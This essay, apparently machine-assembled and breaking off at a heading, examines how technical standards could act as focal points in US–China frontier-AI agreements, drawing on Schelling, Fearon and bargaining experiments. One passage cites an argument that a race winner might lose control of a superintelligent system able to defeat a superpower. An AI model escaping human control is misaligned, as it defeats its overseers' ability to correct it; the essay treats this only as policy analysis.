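# Standards as focal points for international AI agreements, and whether powerful states or a neutral body should set them

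## Background: standards, focal points and the question of who sets them

International agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would depend on standards, which are shared, written rules for measuring, testing and reporting on those models. States can agree that they need a standard and still disagree about which one, because different standards put the costs on different firms.

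Suppose two rival states both want limits on dangerous AI. Both would accept a rule that no company may release a frontier model until it passes an evaluation, which tests what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. State A proposes several months of trials by human experts. Its companies already employ such experts, while State B's companies would lose time hiring them. State B proposes automated tests, which inspectors from both countries would run on the developer's own computers. Its companies publish most of their models anyway and have little to hide from inspectors, while State A's companies have trade secrets to lose. If both tests catch the same dangers, the states disagree only about what they or their firms would give up by complying, such as money, time, secrets or capabilities they would otherwise build. Both states would be better off with either test than with no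 deal, but they could still fail to agree.

Real diplomacy has not got this far. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But at the summit that followed in Shenzhen, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). So, for now, we can only suppose that both rivals want limits. Their positions in the race differ too. *International Agreements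 to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that each side's incentives when entering an agreement may depend heavily on that gap.

### Standards, laws and treaties

Two of the main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define a standard as a document, established by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes more sharply between "standards", which are voluntary, and "technical regulations", with which firms must comply.

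For AI, it is more convenient to use "standard" loosely, to mean any written, shared rule for how to measure, report, test or build something. A standard may be voluntary or made binding by law. It can come from ISO, but two governments could also take their rule from a ministry or write it themselves.

Unlike a standard, a law is binding on those under a state's jurisdiction. A treaty binds states to each other, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines it as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Laws and treaties often rely on standards for technical detail. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows the standards of two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is presumed to have complied with the act. Cihon notes in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that the Safety of Life at Sea treaty refers to ISO product standards. A standard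 can therefore be optional for a company in one country and compulsory in another.

### Compatibility, measurement and performance

Some standards make things fit together. Railway gauge is the usual example, because a train cannot run on track of two different widths. An AI example is ITU-T Y.3176, which helps operators integrate AI into telecommunications networks. Roberts and Ziosi point out that developers of advanced AI have shown little demand for such standards, since one company's model rarely has to work with another's.

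Other standards define how to measure something. The kilogram lets a buyer and a seller agree on a weight without trusting each other's scales. For AI, the obvious candidate is a rule for counting compute, the calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The rule has to specify which operations to count, because two honest developers who count differently will report different figures for the same model.

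A performance standard specifies the result a product must achieve. A bicycle helmet, for example, must keep the force on the head below a limit in a drop test, whatever it is made from. An AI version might require that a model's safeguards block a given share of attempts to obtain instructions for a weapon. The WTO agreement's code of good practice prefers performance requirements to design requirements where appropriate. Performance requirements have an advantage for rival states, since each country's firms can reach the required result in their own way. But the standard is only as good as the test used to measure that result, so a pass mark of 99% means little until the parties have agreed on the test.

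### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why some standards spread by themselves and others do not. In each table below, the first number is the payoff to the player on the left and the second is the payoff to the player along the top. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters except where they are used in arithmetic.

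**Pure coordination.** Two strangers must meet in New York tomorrow and cannot contact each other beforehand. Neither cares where they meet.

| | Grand Central | Times Square |
|---|---|---|
| **Grand Central** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Times Square** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table gives no reason to prefer one place to the other, but people manage to coordinate anyway. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling put this question to a group made up largely of students, and many picked the same spot, the information desk under the clock at Grand Central Station. They also tended to choose the same hour, noon, according to the American Economic Association's account of this informal survey. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an outcome that parties expect each other to choose because it stands out, when several outcomes would be acceptable to all.

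Which answer stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling explained in an interview (*Thomas Schelling*, Steelman 2005) that most of those students attended men's or women's colleges in New England, met their dates in New York and arrived by train at Grand Central. Later students almost never named Grand Central. The idea of focal points had come to him on a drive across the country, after he and two friends lost each other in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon separately working out where to meet if it happened again, and that evening found that they had all chosen the main post office. Every city had exactly one, any police officer could point the way, and they were already collecting their mail there.

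Schelling told Steelman that people who bargain openly also need something to bring them to "a common expectation of an outcome". He suggested that whatever helps people coordinate without talking may also help them negotiate, for instance over how to divide spoils or labour. He was inferring this from the survey, which tested only people who could not talk and had nothing to quarrel about.

Textbooks call **coordination with conflicting preferences** the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but favour different entertainments. States A and B are in the same position. Both want a common test, but each wants its own test to be chosen.

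| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A's test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have settled on A's test, B has no reason to switch, because switching would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. But settling on a test is hard. Suppose the two must choose simultaneously with nothing to guide them. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each insists on its own test 60% of the time. They then choose the same test only 48% of the time, and each averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both used its rival's test. If they instead tossed a coin to choose the test, and each expected the other to obey the result, each would average 2.5.

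Both agreements in this table lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements in which no party can gain without another losing. Moving from one to the other helps B exactly as much as it hurts A. This is a bargaining problem because all parties prefer several of the possible agreements to no agreement, but rank them differently. Appealing to the common interest does not help them choose between these two, because both serve it equally well.

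**The Prisoner's Dilemma.** Once the states have chosen a test and signed the agreement, each must decide whether to apply the test honestly to its own companies.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Cheat** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by cheating, and the same holds for B. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would have got 2 by complying. A focal point cannot solve this, because each state already knows what the agreement requires and still does better by breaking it. Changing the payoffs helps. If inspectors catch every cheat and the penalty is 2 points, cheating on an honest partner yields 1 instead of 3, and complying becomes the better choice. The temptation to break an agreement once it exists is the enforcement problem. A deal on frontier AI would probably involve both problems, which the political scientist James Fearon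 has modelled as two stages of one negotiation.

### The early case for AI standards

Cihon, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, used two of these games in 2019 in an early argument for international AI standards. Cihon's "network" standards are coordination games. A phone is more useful the more other phones it can call, so firms adopt the common protocol without anyone forcing them. "Enforced" standards restrain harm to others, as pollution rules do. They resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma and need audits, certificates or regulators behind them, but they can still spread widely. Certifying one facility to ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, could cost more than $100,000, yet the standard had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017 because the certificate improved a firm's standing with regulators.

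The Battle of the Sexes appears there only in a footnote acknowledging that one party to a coordination game may gain more than the other even though both benefit. That may be enough for firms choosing a plug, but rival states choosing a safety test would be fighting over the unequal gain.

Cihon expected standards to spread safe practices, make development more efficient and build trust between states. On trust, Cihon argued that a modest agreement on definitions or measurements can make a stricter one easier to reach, citing the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework that preceded the binding Montreal Protocol. That sequence fits the argument but does not show that the first agreement caused the second. Cihon also acknowledged that market forces alone would not produce safety standards for basic research, and that the leading AI laboratories that shared such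 concerns were then absent from the standards committees.

Companies have since been slow to adopt AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but that this standard was an exception. One reason for the slow uptake was competition from similar documents by industry groups and government institutes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may add to this competition. In September 2026 they were considering a self-regulatory body to set AI safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

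Some scientists still hope for cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk-management standards and risk evaluations among the areas where rivals could both gain, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison depends on the claim that such work gives nobody much of a competitive edge. That may well be true of research on how to test, but it is less clearly true of a compulsory test that delays one country's companies by months and the other's by days.

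### Who writes standards

National agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and China's State Administration for Market Regulation organise their countries' standards work, though NIST acts mainly as a convenor and the Chinese agency directs more of the work itself (Kerry, 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*). ISO and IEC are private international bodies that run a joint committee on AI. Their members, one national standards organisation per country, vote on drafts. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, launched a group on trust and identity for AI agents in July 2026 (Davison, 2026, *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*). Treaty organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, oversee standards in a single field under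 a mandate from their member states. Government AI institutes publish guidance and benchmarks that often work much as formal standards do, and several of these institutes cooperate in an international network.

These categories overlap. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (People's Daily, 2026) reports the Chinese regulator's claim that China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, so a document can carry an international body's name and still owe much to one government. Under the WTO agreement, a body is international if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. A neutral body would have to meet a harder test, which is that no single state controls it and that states expect it not to favour any of them.

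States that want a joint agreement on frontier AI face two questions. The first is whether a standard can settle how they share the costs of safety. To do so, it would have to stand out so clearly that even the state that prefers another rule stops expecting to get it. The second is whether it matters who wrote the standard. Schelling's students had no reason to care who built Grand Central, but a government may care a great deal who wrote a testing rule, because it may suspect that a rival chose the rule to benefit itself. It may still adopt the rule if the rival is powerful enough that everyone expects the rule to prevail.

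## Why sharing the costs of AI safety is a bargaining problem

How much a state gives up for safety depends on whether its companies lead the field, trail by some months, or do not build frontier models.

An evaluation with a fixed price takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget, so testing tends to be a greater burden for the side that is behind. A state without frontier firms pays nothing for testing, except perhaps a share of the inspectors' salaries, but it has to trust results that it may lack the experts to check.

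When a safety rule delays AI development, who loses depends on how the rule is written. Suppose one company is seven months ahead of another. If every new model must wait three months before release, the lead stays at seven months. But if every company must stop at a common capability ceiling until safety research catches up, the follower can keep going until it reaches the ceiling, and the lead disappears. A state without frontier firms has no competitive position to lose, but its hospitals and businesses wait longer for better models.

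The leader risks the most from disclosure because it has the most secrets worth stealing, while the follower may learn more from mutual inspections than it reveals. But followers can fear inspectors too. The Soviet Union refused on-site arms inspections in the 1950s because it did not trust American promises that the inspectors would not spy, as Fearon recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied any such plan, Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." A state without frontier firms has little to hide, unless it hosts foreign companies' data centres.

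*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a "tax on capability" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. The capability a state forgoes, meaning what it could have built but did not, depends on its position in the race. If every state froze AI development at its current level, the leader would keep its lead and the follower would give up its chance to overtake. A state without frontier firms would give up models it was not about to build, although a permanent freeze would also stop it from building them later.

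The leader would therefore rather freeze everyone at their current level than set a common ceiling, while the follower would prefer the ceiling. If both prefer either rule to an unrestricted race, they have a bargaining problem.

### Two deals and two phases

Political scientists used to sort international problems into those where states struggle to choose an agreement and those where they struggle to keep one. Fearon argued that states nearly always face both problems, first choosing among many possible treaties and then holding each other to the one they chose.

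Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals, x and y. State 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y, much as states A and B preferred different tests. Each deal is a number from 0 to 1, which is what state 1 gets each year. State 2 gets the rest, so if x is 0.7, state 1 gets 0.7 a year under that deal and state 2 gets 0.3. Without a deal, state 1 loses c1 a year and state 2 loses c2.

In the first phase, each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in and accepts the other's. Economists call this a war of attrition. Holding out harms the states because the yearly losses continue and later benefits are worth less than earlier ones. The discount rate, r, measures how quickly benefits lose value with delay. At r = 0.1, a benefit loses about a tenth of its value for each year of waiting, so a low r means a state cares a lot about the future.

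In the second phase, the states carry out the deal they chose, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that repeats indefinitely. A state that cheats gets *a* per year, more than any deal would give it, while its partner keeps complying and suffers for it. The partner notices the cheating only after a detection lag, Δ. From then on neither state complies, and they go back to losing *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year, respectively.

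Cheating therefore brings a temporary gain and then a permanent loss. By comparing this with the steady income from complying, Fearon showed that both states will keep to a deal z (which stands for either x or y) if

rΔ ≤ min{ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c2)/(a − 1 + z)] }

The left side grows when states are more impatient or take longer to detect cheating. The two logarithms (ln) are the limits it can reach before states 1 and 2, respectively, would gain by cheating. The smaller logarithm is the limit for the agreement, because cheating by either state is enough to end it.

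Suppose a state gains 2 a year by cheating, each state loses 0.5 a year without a deal, and r is 0.1. Under the 0.7 deal, state 2 gets only 0.3, so it has more reason to cheat than state 1. It will still comply if state 1 would catch it within about 3.9 years. Lopsided deals like this are harder to enforce than an even split, under which both states would comply even if cheating took up to 5.1 years to detect.

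These lags are far too long for AI. A state that cheated for nearly four years could get so far ahead that punishment no longer hurt it. Fearon acknowledges in general terms that retaliation may fail when a state's gains increase its future bargaining power.

If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously, and any talks are for show. Fearon describes the American side of the 1950s arms talks in much this way. Holding out becomes a problem when both deals would last, because the state that gets its preferred deal then benefits from it for a long time.

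### Why patience makes a deal harder to reach

If neither state gives in at once, the expected delay in years is

t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

Suppose x = 0.7, y = 0.3, c1 = c2 = 0.5 and r = 0.1. From the day they sign, each state would get 0.4 a year more from its preferred deal than from the other, which is worth 0.4 divided by r, or 4, at signing. If state 1 holds out for another year, it loses about 0.8, which is the 0.3 it could have had from the worse deal plus the 0.5 it loses without any deal. Holding out is worthwhile if state 2 has at least a 20% chance of giving in during the year, since 20% of 4 is 0.8. The same calculation applies to state 2. In equilibrium, each state gives in at the rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. That rate is 20% a year for each state, so they reach agreement at a rate of 40% a year, and the average wait is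 2.5 years.

Halving the discount rate doubles the prize to 8. Even a 10% chance is then worth waiting for, and the expected delay doubles to 5 years. Moving the deals closer together, to 0.55 and 0.45, cuts the prize to 1 and the delay to about half a year. The last column below shows how slow detection could be before one of the states would cheat, again assuming that a state gains 2 a year by cheating.

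| Deals (x and y) | Discount rate (r) | Expected delay | Longest workable detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.05 | 5 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 years | 4.8 years |

The more patient states in the second row can enforce a deal even if they are slow to detect cheating, but they take twice as long to sign one. Earlier theorists concentrated on enforcement and concluded that caring about the future helps states cooperate. Fearon found that although patience makes a deal easier to enforce, it also makes one harder to reach.

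Holding out for the better deal also gains the states nothing on average. In the first row, the better deal has a present value of 7 and the worse one 3. Because of the delay, each state can expect only 3, the same as if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day. If they had tossed a coin that day and honoured the result, each could have expected 5.

Negotiators of an AI treaty meant to last for decades would have a strong reason to hold out for better terms. They would have less reason to do so over a two-year trial standard, since Fearon finds that states settle faster when they expect a deal to matter only briefly. The trial would lose this advantage if everyone expected it to become permanent.

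States also hold out to show that they can tolerate delay. In another version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal, and each of the two possible deals gives everything to one state. At a discount rate of 0.1, a state losing 1.8 a year gives in after just over a year, while one losing 1.2 would wait eleven years. The state that needs the agreement less tends to get its way, which fits the political scientist Stephen Krasner's argument about power.

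The evidence for this argument is suggestive at best. Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not "cheaply" give up. Dulles seems to have been holding out for a better deal, but Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If so, the two sides had no mutually acceptable agreement to delay.

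Fearon could not test the effect of patience directly, because nobody can easily measure a government's discount rate. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) instead varied the chance that a laboratory game would continue. Pairs of players divided a sum of money, knowing that one of them would be in a stronger position from the second round on. Once players had some experience, they rejected 63% of first offers when another round was likely and 51% when it was unlikely. With 36 people in each group, that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The result supports the idea that a longer future can make agreement harder, but the experiment tested an older model of Fearon's, in which players reject offers because they fear their opponent's future strength, and not the war of attrition.

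### Why states cannot always split the difference

Fearon's model limits the two states to two possible deals, so they cannot compromise on something in between. He calls this probably the model's most restrictive assumption. Most models predict that bargainers will agree at once if they can divide the benefits however they like and know each other's interests. If they are unsure of each other's interests, some models still predict long delays and others do not.

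Compromise may work badly for standards, however. In *All or Nothing*, Urpelainen (2009) argues that national standards often differ so much in design that no simple blend of them would work. Each government wants its own standard to become the international one so that its companies don't have to change anything. Governments may threaten each other to get their way, or settle for a watered-down standard that works less well and costs more to adopt than it should.

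In Urpelainen's illustration, a state that gets its way completely receives 1, but if the two states split the difference, each receives only a quarter. Both would rather toss a coin, which gives each a half on average. The testing dispute between states A and B could easily be like this. A compromise that combined expert trials with automated tests might force companies both to hire the experts and to admit the inspectors, leaving each state with the burden it had hoped to avoid.

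Tossing a coin works only if the loser accepts the result. Urpelainen suggests that states sometimes solve this problem through arbitration, where a tribunal usually names one winner and the loser would damage its reputation by publicly backing out. Urpelainen cites A. M. Stuyt's survey of 451 arbitrations between states, of which 225 had a clear winner and only 30 were reasonably certain to be compromises.

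Existing laws can also rule out a compromise. A country with strict laws on business secrets cannot easily join an agreement that requires governments to share company data. This problem came up when the United States and European countries tried to harmonise chemical testing through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They agreed to accept each other's test data but made little progress on common rules for notifying regulators about chemicals. Urpelainen, who drew on 25 interviews, attributes this difference to how much each side would have had to change at home. Governments should therefore agree early, before companies and regulators have adapted to national rules. Testing rules for frontier AI are still new, so governments may still be able to do this.

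Negotiators can meet halfway on some AI standards, such as a compute threshold, which is the amount of training compute above which duties apply. But they don't always compromise, even when the dispute is over a number. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and a major sticking point was how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban that required no on-site inspections.

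Talks do not always stall in Fearon's model. If states lose a lot by going without a deal, even the slowest equilibrium can produce an agreement within a year more often than not. In faster equilibria, a state may give in immediately, and an obvious outcome may help states reach one of these equilibria. Real talks also stall for reasons outside the model, such as technical complexity, scientific disagreement and domestic politics. When more than two states are involved, a state that holds out risks seeing the others sign without it. That risk should discourage most states from stalling, but it puts little pressure on the United States or China, because an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without them.

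### Is an AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

So far both states have wanted a deal that they could enforce, but some researchers doubt that an AI race allows one. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each developer does better by racing, no matter what the others do, and all would be better off if everyone held back. A computer has checked the proofs, but they don't establish whether real governments and companies have these payoffs.

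*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence from its advocates' own premise, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper says, a rival might go to war to stop the project. The winner might also lose control of a system capable of defeating a superpower, and even if it kept control, whoever ran the system could overturn the winner's democracy. A state that believed all this would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected others to. This is an assurance game, or trust dilemma.

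| | Pause | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. Both states pausing and both states racing are therefore equilibria, so what each state does depends on what it expects the other to do.

Roussel and colleagues fit both games into one model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mostly on how bad states think the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If they fear it little, both race, especially when the race is close. If they fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. The 15% is an estimate based on expert surveys, and governments may see the danger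 quite differently. Much of the disagreement about which game states are playing is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how much winning is worth.

### When expectations can change the outcome

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a race between two companies. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. Whenever the best model is more capable than safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race or "pace", meaning that the leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then advances with it no faster than safety research allows.

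The companies' choices depend on λ, a measure of the risk from racing. They also depend on α, the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β, the rate at which those profits shrink as its rival improves.

| Risk from racing (λ) | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

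In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, between the two, so both racing and pacing are possible. Neither company wants to slow down alone, because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing on. But two equally advanced companies would both gain by pacing together, which earns them 0.40 each.

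Shared expectations matter only in this middle range. A company that expects its rival to hold back will still race if racing is the only equilibrium, and companies don't need a shared expectation to avoid a permanent race if pacing is the only equilibrium. The middle range of risks has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when rivals hurt each other more and when safety research is slower.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can also have several equilibria. The second phase of Fearon's model is such a game, and when states can detect cheating quickly enough, they can sustain deal x, deal y or no cooperation at all. For states that expect to deal with each other for years, the speed of detection may therefore matter more than which of the two games best describes a single round.

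Companies can use a model internally before they release it, so rivals may not detect their progress for months. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a company that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, provided the risk never climbs too high, pacing survives only if this delay in detection is short enough. They suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, track what companies are building internally. That would make cheating less attractive, but it would require the disclosure that leaders have most reason to resist.

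The players in this model are companies, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, a disaster costs the companies only their profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down, though it might have military reasons to race.

The two companies also have an easier task than governments would, because both companies can see how far safety research has come and where they need to stop. Governments would first have to agree on how to measure the danger and how much of it to accept, and each would prefer the limit that cost its own companies least.

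## How a focal point settles a bargain, and when it fails

Schelling's students needed a clue because they could not talk to each other. Diplomats can talk for years, but a clue may still help them. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that negotiators cannot work out when to stop conceding just by talking.

Suppose states A and B must share the cost of inspecting AI data centres, and each would pay up to 70% of the bill rather than lose the agreement. Any split in which A pays between 30% and 70% is then better for both than no deal. If A offers to pay 57%, B can hold out for 58%, knowing that A would rather pay the extra than walk away. But A can hold out for 56% for the same reason. Neither has grounds for insisting on one number rather than the next, so the share each will accept depends on what it expects the other to accept.

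Schelling thought the guessing stops at an outcome both sides can tell apart from those around it. A bargainer who has been demanding 60% can plausibly stop at 50%, but one who comes down to 49% will look ready to keep conceding. The case for 50% may be weak, but its defender can at least ask where else the two sides would settle.

Focal points would explain why round numbers, precedents and the status quo influence negotiations so much. During the Second World War, governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, an international relief agency, and settled on 1% of gross national product. Oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on a 50–50 split within a few years after the war. A mediator can also make one outcome stand out. Schelling suspected that bargainers often accept a mediator's proposal out of resignation, whether or not they find it fair.

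Schelling tried this out on small, informal samples. In one game, one person had lost $16 and another had found it. They could keep the money only if, without talking, they wrote down claims that added up to no more than $16. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then left. All eight owners and all seven finders claimed those amounts. In another game, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill, also without talking. Twelve of the 16 players split it $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players split the bill evenly, apparently because the incomes no longer stood out.

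### What a focal point needs

A focal point works only if every party notices it and knows that the others have noticed it too. A mathematician lost in an oddly shaped field and trying to meet someone there might think of walking to its centre of gravity, but should do so only if the other person is also a mathematician.

A focal point must also stand out clearly from the alternatives. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet a partner. The eleven who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

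Finally, every party must prefer the focal point to no deal. A state that would rather walk away has no reason to care what terms the others expect it to accept.

A focal point can favor one side. If two people who dislike walking both head for the only house on the map, the one who starts closer walks less. Schelling wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers" about where their signal comes from. If he was right, a state would accept even a rival's test, provided the test was conspicuous enough and the state had no better way to reach agreement.

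### What the experiments found

People are good at finding focal points when their interests don't conflict. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden compared people who could give any answer they liked with people trying to match a partner's answer. Geurts (2015) gives some of their figures. When asked for a year, 61% of those trying to match wrote 1990, while the most popular answer among those choosing freely was 1971, with 8%. When asked for a colour, people choosing freely most often chose blue, but 59% of those trying to match chose red. Those trying to match were evidently looking for the answer that others would expect, which was not always their own favourite.

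Schelling's early results were encouraging even when interests conflicted. He asked each player to choose heads or tails. If both players chose heads, one would get $3 and the other $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. States A and B faced the same payoffs in their dispute over tests. Sixteen of the 22 players who would do better under heads chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who would do worse. At those rates, a random pair would match 58% of the time, compared with 48% in the equilibrium where the players have nothing to guide them.

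Later experiments found that focal points can fail when players prefer different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had players choose between two options, X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so a random pair would have matched 64% of the time. The experimenters then made X pay more for one player and Y pay more for the other. A difference of ten cents cut the matching rate to 38%, below the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The rate was 46% with a difference of $1 and 47% with a difference of $5, according to the review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

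Labels like X and Y may be weak clues. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) used a game closer to a real negotiation. Two players saw a grid with two discs, each worth money. Without talking, each player claimed a disc, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games, one disc lay near each player's base, which suggested that players should take the nearer disc. In others, the discs' positions gave no such hint. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to collect.

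| Values of the two discs | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| 10 and 1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

The hint still helped when the players' interests conflicted slightly, but it helped less as the conflict grew. In the last row, the difference was not statistically significant.

None of these players could talk, but Schelling argued that focal points should also matter in open negotiations with a deadline. Just before the deadline, neither side has time to reply, so both in effect make their final claims without communicating. If both know how that last round would end, neither will accept anything worse beforehand. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* by giving pairs 90 seconds to claim discs, see each other's claims and revise their own.

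Talking helped a great deal. With discs worth £6 and £5, only five of 156 pairs ended with nothing. The hint still affected who got more, since the larger disc went to the nearer player in 100 pairs and to the other player in 51. With discs worth £8 and £3, 37 pairs ended with nothing. The nearer player got the larger disc in 64 pairs and the smaller one in 52, a difference that could easily have been chance. Players also ignored hints that seemed needlessly unfair. In one game, the discs' positions suggested a split of £8 to £3 even though £6 to £5 was possible, and none of the 72 pairs followed the suggestion.

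These results support a modest version of Schelling's claim. A focal point can break a tie between deals that are about equally good and fair, but it is much less likely to make someone accept a heavy loss to a rival. A conspicuous test might therefore settle the bargain between states A and B if it delays B's companies a few weeks longer than A's, but probably not if it delays them a year longer.

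In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) found that obvious clues had little effect when players were told only their own payoffs. Players acted on what they knew about their own interests, even though this could not help them coordinate. Governments often negotiate before they know whom a standard will favour, and the result suggests that this ignorance may not make them readier to follow an obvious clue.

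Conflict over which agreement to choose seems to hinder bargaining more than unequal payoffs do. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng devised a game in which both possible agreements favoured the same player, by as much as 17 to 4. Pairs agreed more often in this game than when the two players preferred different agreements, though less often than when the payoffs were equal. A state that trails in AI may therefore find it easier to accept a standard that favours the leader if every workable alternative does so too.

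### When someone announces the answer

An announcement can be a stronger clue than a label. Russell Cooper and colleagues had pairs play a game in which one agreement gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other agreement did the reverse. As Isoni and colleagues recount, pairs reached the first player's preferred agreement only 19% of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message saying what they planned to do, and the second player could not reply, the figure rose to 96%. Schelling had noted that someone who can send messages but not receive them is in a strong position, because nobody can make them a counter-offer. Governments lack this advantage because their rivals can always reply.

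The legal scholars Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler studied how an outsider's announcement affects play in Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player wants the other to back down and both do badly if neither does. Players tended to follow an announcement that highlighted one outcome, even if it came from an openly random device. A human announcer had a significantly stronger effect than the device only when chosen on merit. So an outside body may be able to help rivals settle even if it has little authority, but a reputation for competence could make it more effective.

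### From players to states

The players in these experiments were individuals, often students, bargaining over small sums. Governments are large organisations and may reason differently. The closest available evidence comes from Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, who had two people act together as one player. These pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close. This is encouraging, but a foreign ministry is still very different from two people sharing a decision.

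Higher stakes do not seem to help. When Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tripled the payoffs in a game like Crawford's, players with conflicting interests followed the labels no more than before. Players' backgrounds may matter, however. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing offered Indian and American players one equal agreement and two unequal ones. Indians were more likely to follow a hint that favoured one player, while Americans responded more strongly to a hint that favoured equality. Negotiators from Washington and Beijing may likewise disagree about which outcome is obvious.

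Unlike the players, states can also ask for something in return on another issue, wait for a new government, or build up their own AI industry before resuming talks. These options should weaken focal points, because a state can change the bargain when it dislikes the obvious outcome. But states can also draw precedents from a long shared history, which anonymous players lack. Schelling did not rest his case about states on his games. He found two facts more persuasive than his whole analysis in showing that enemies can limit a war without formal talks: the Korean War stayed limited, and armies did not use gas in the Second World War.

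### A court that picks the point

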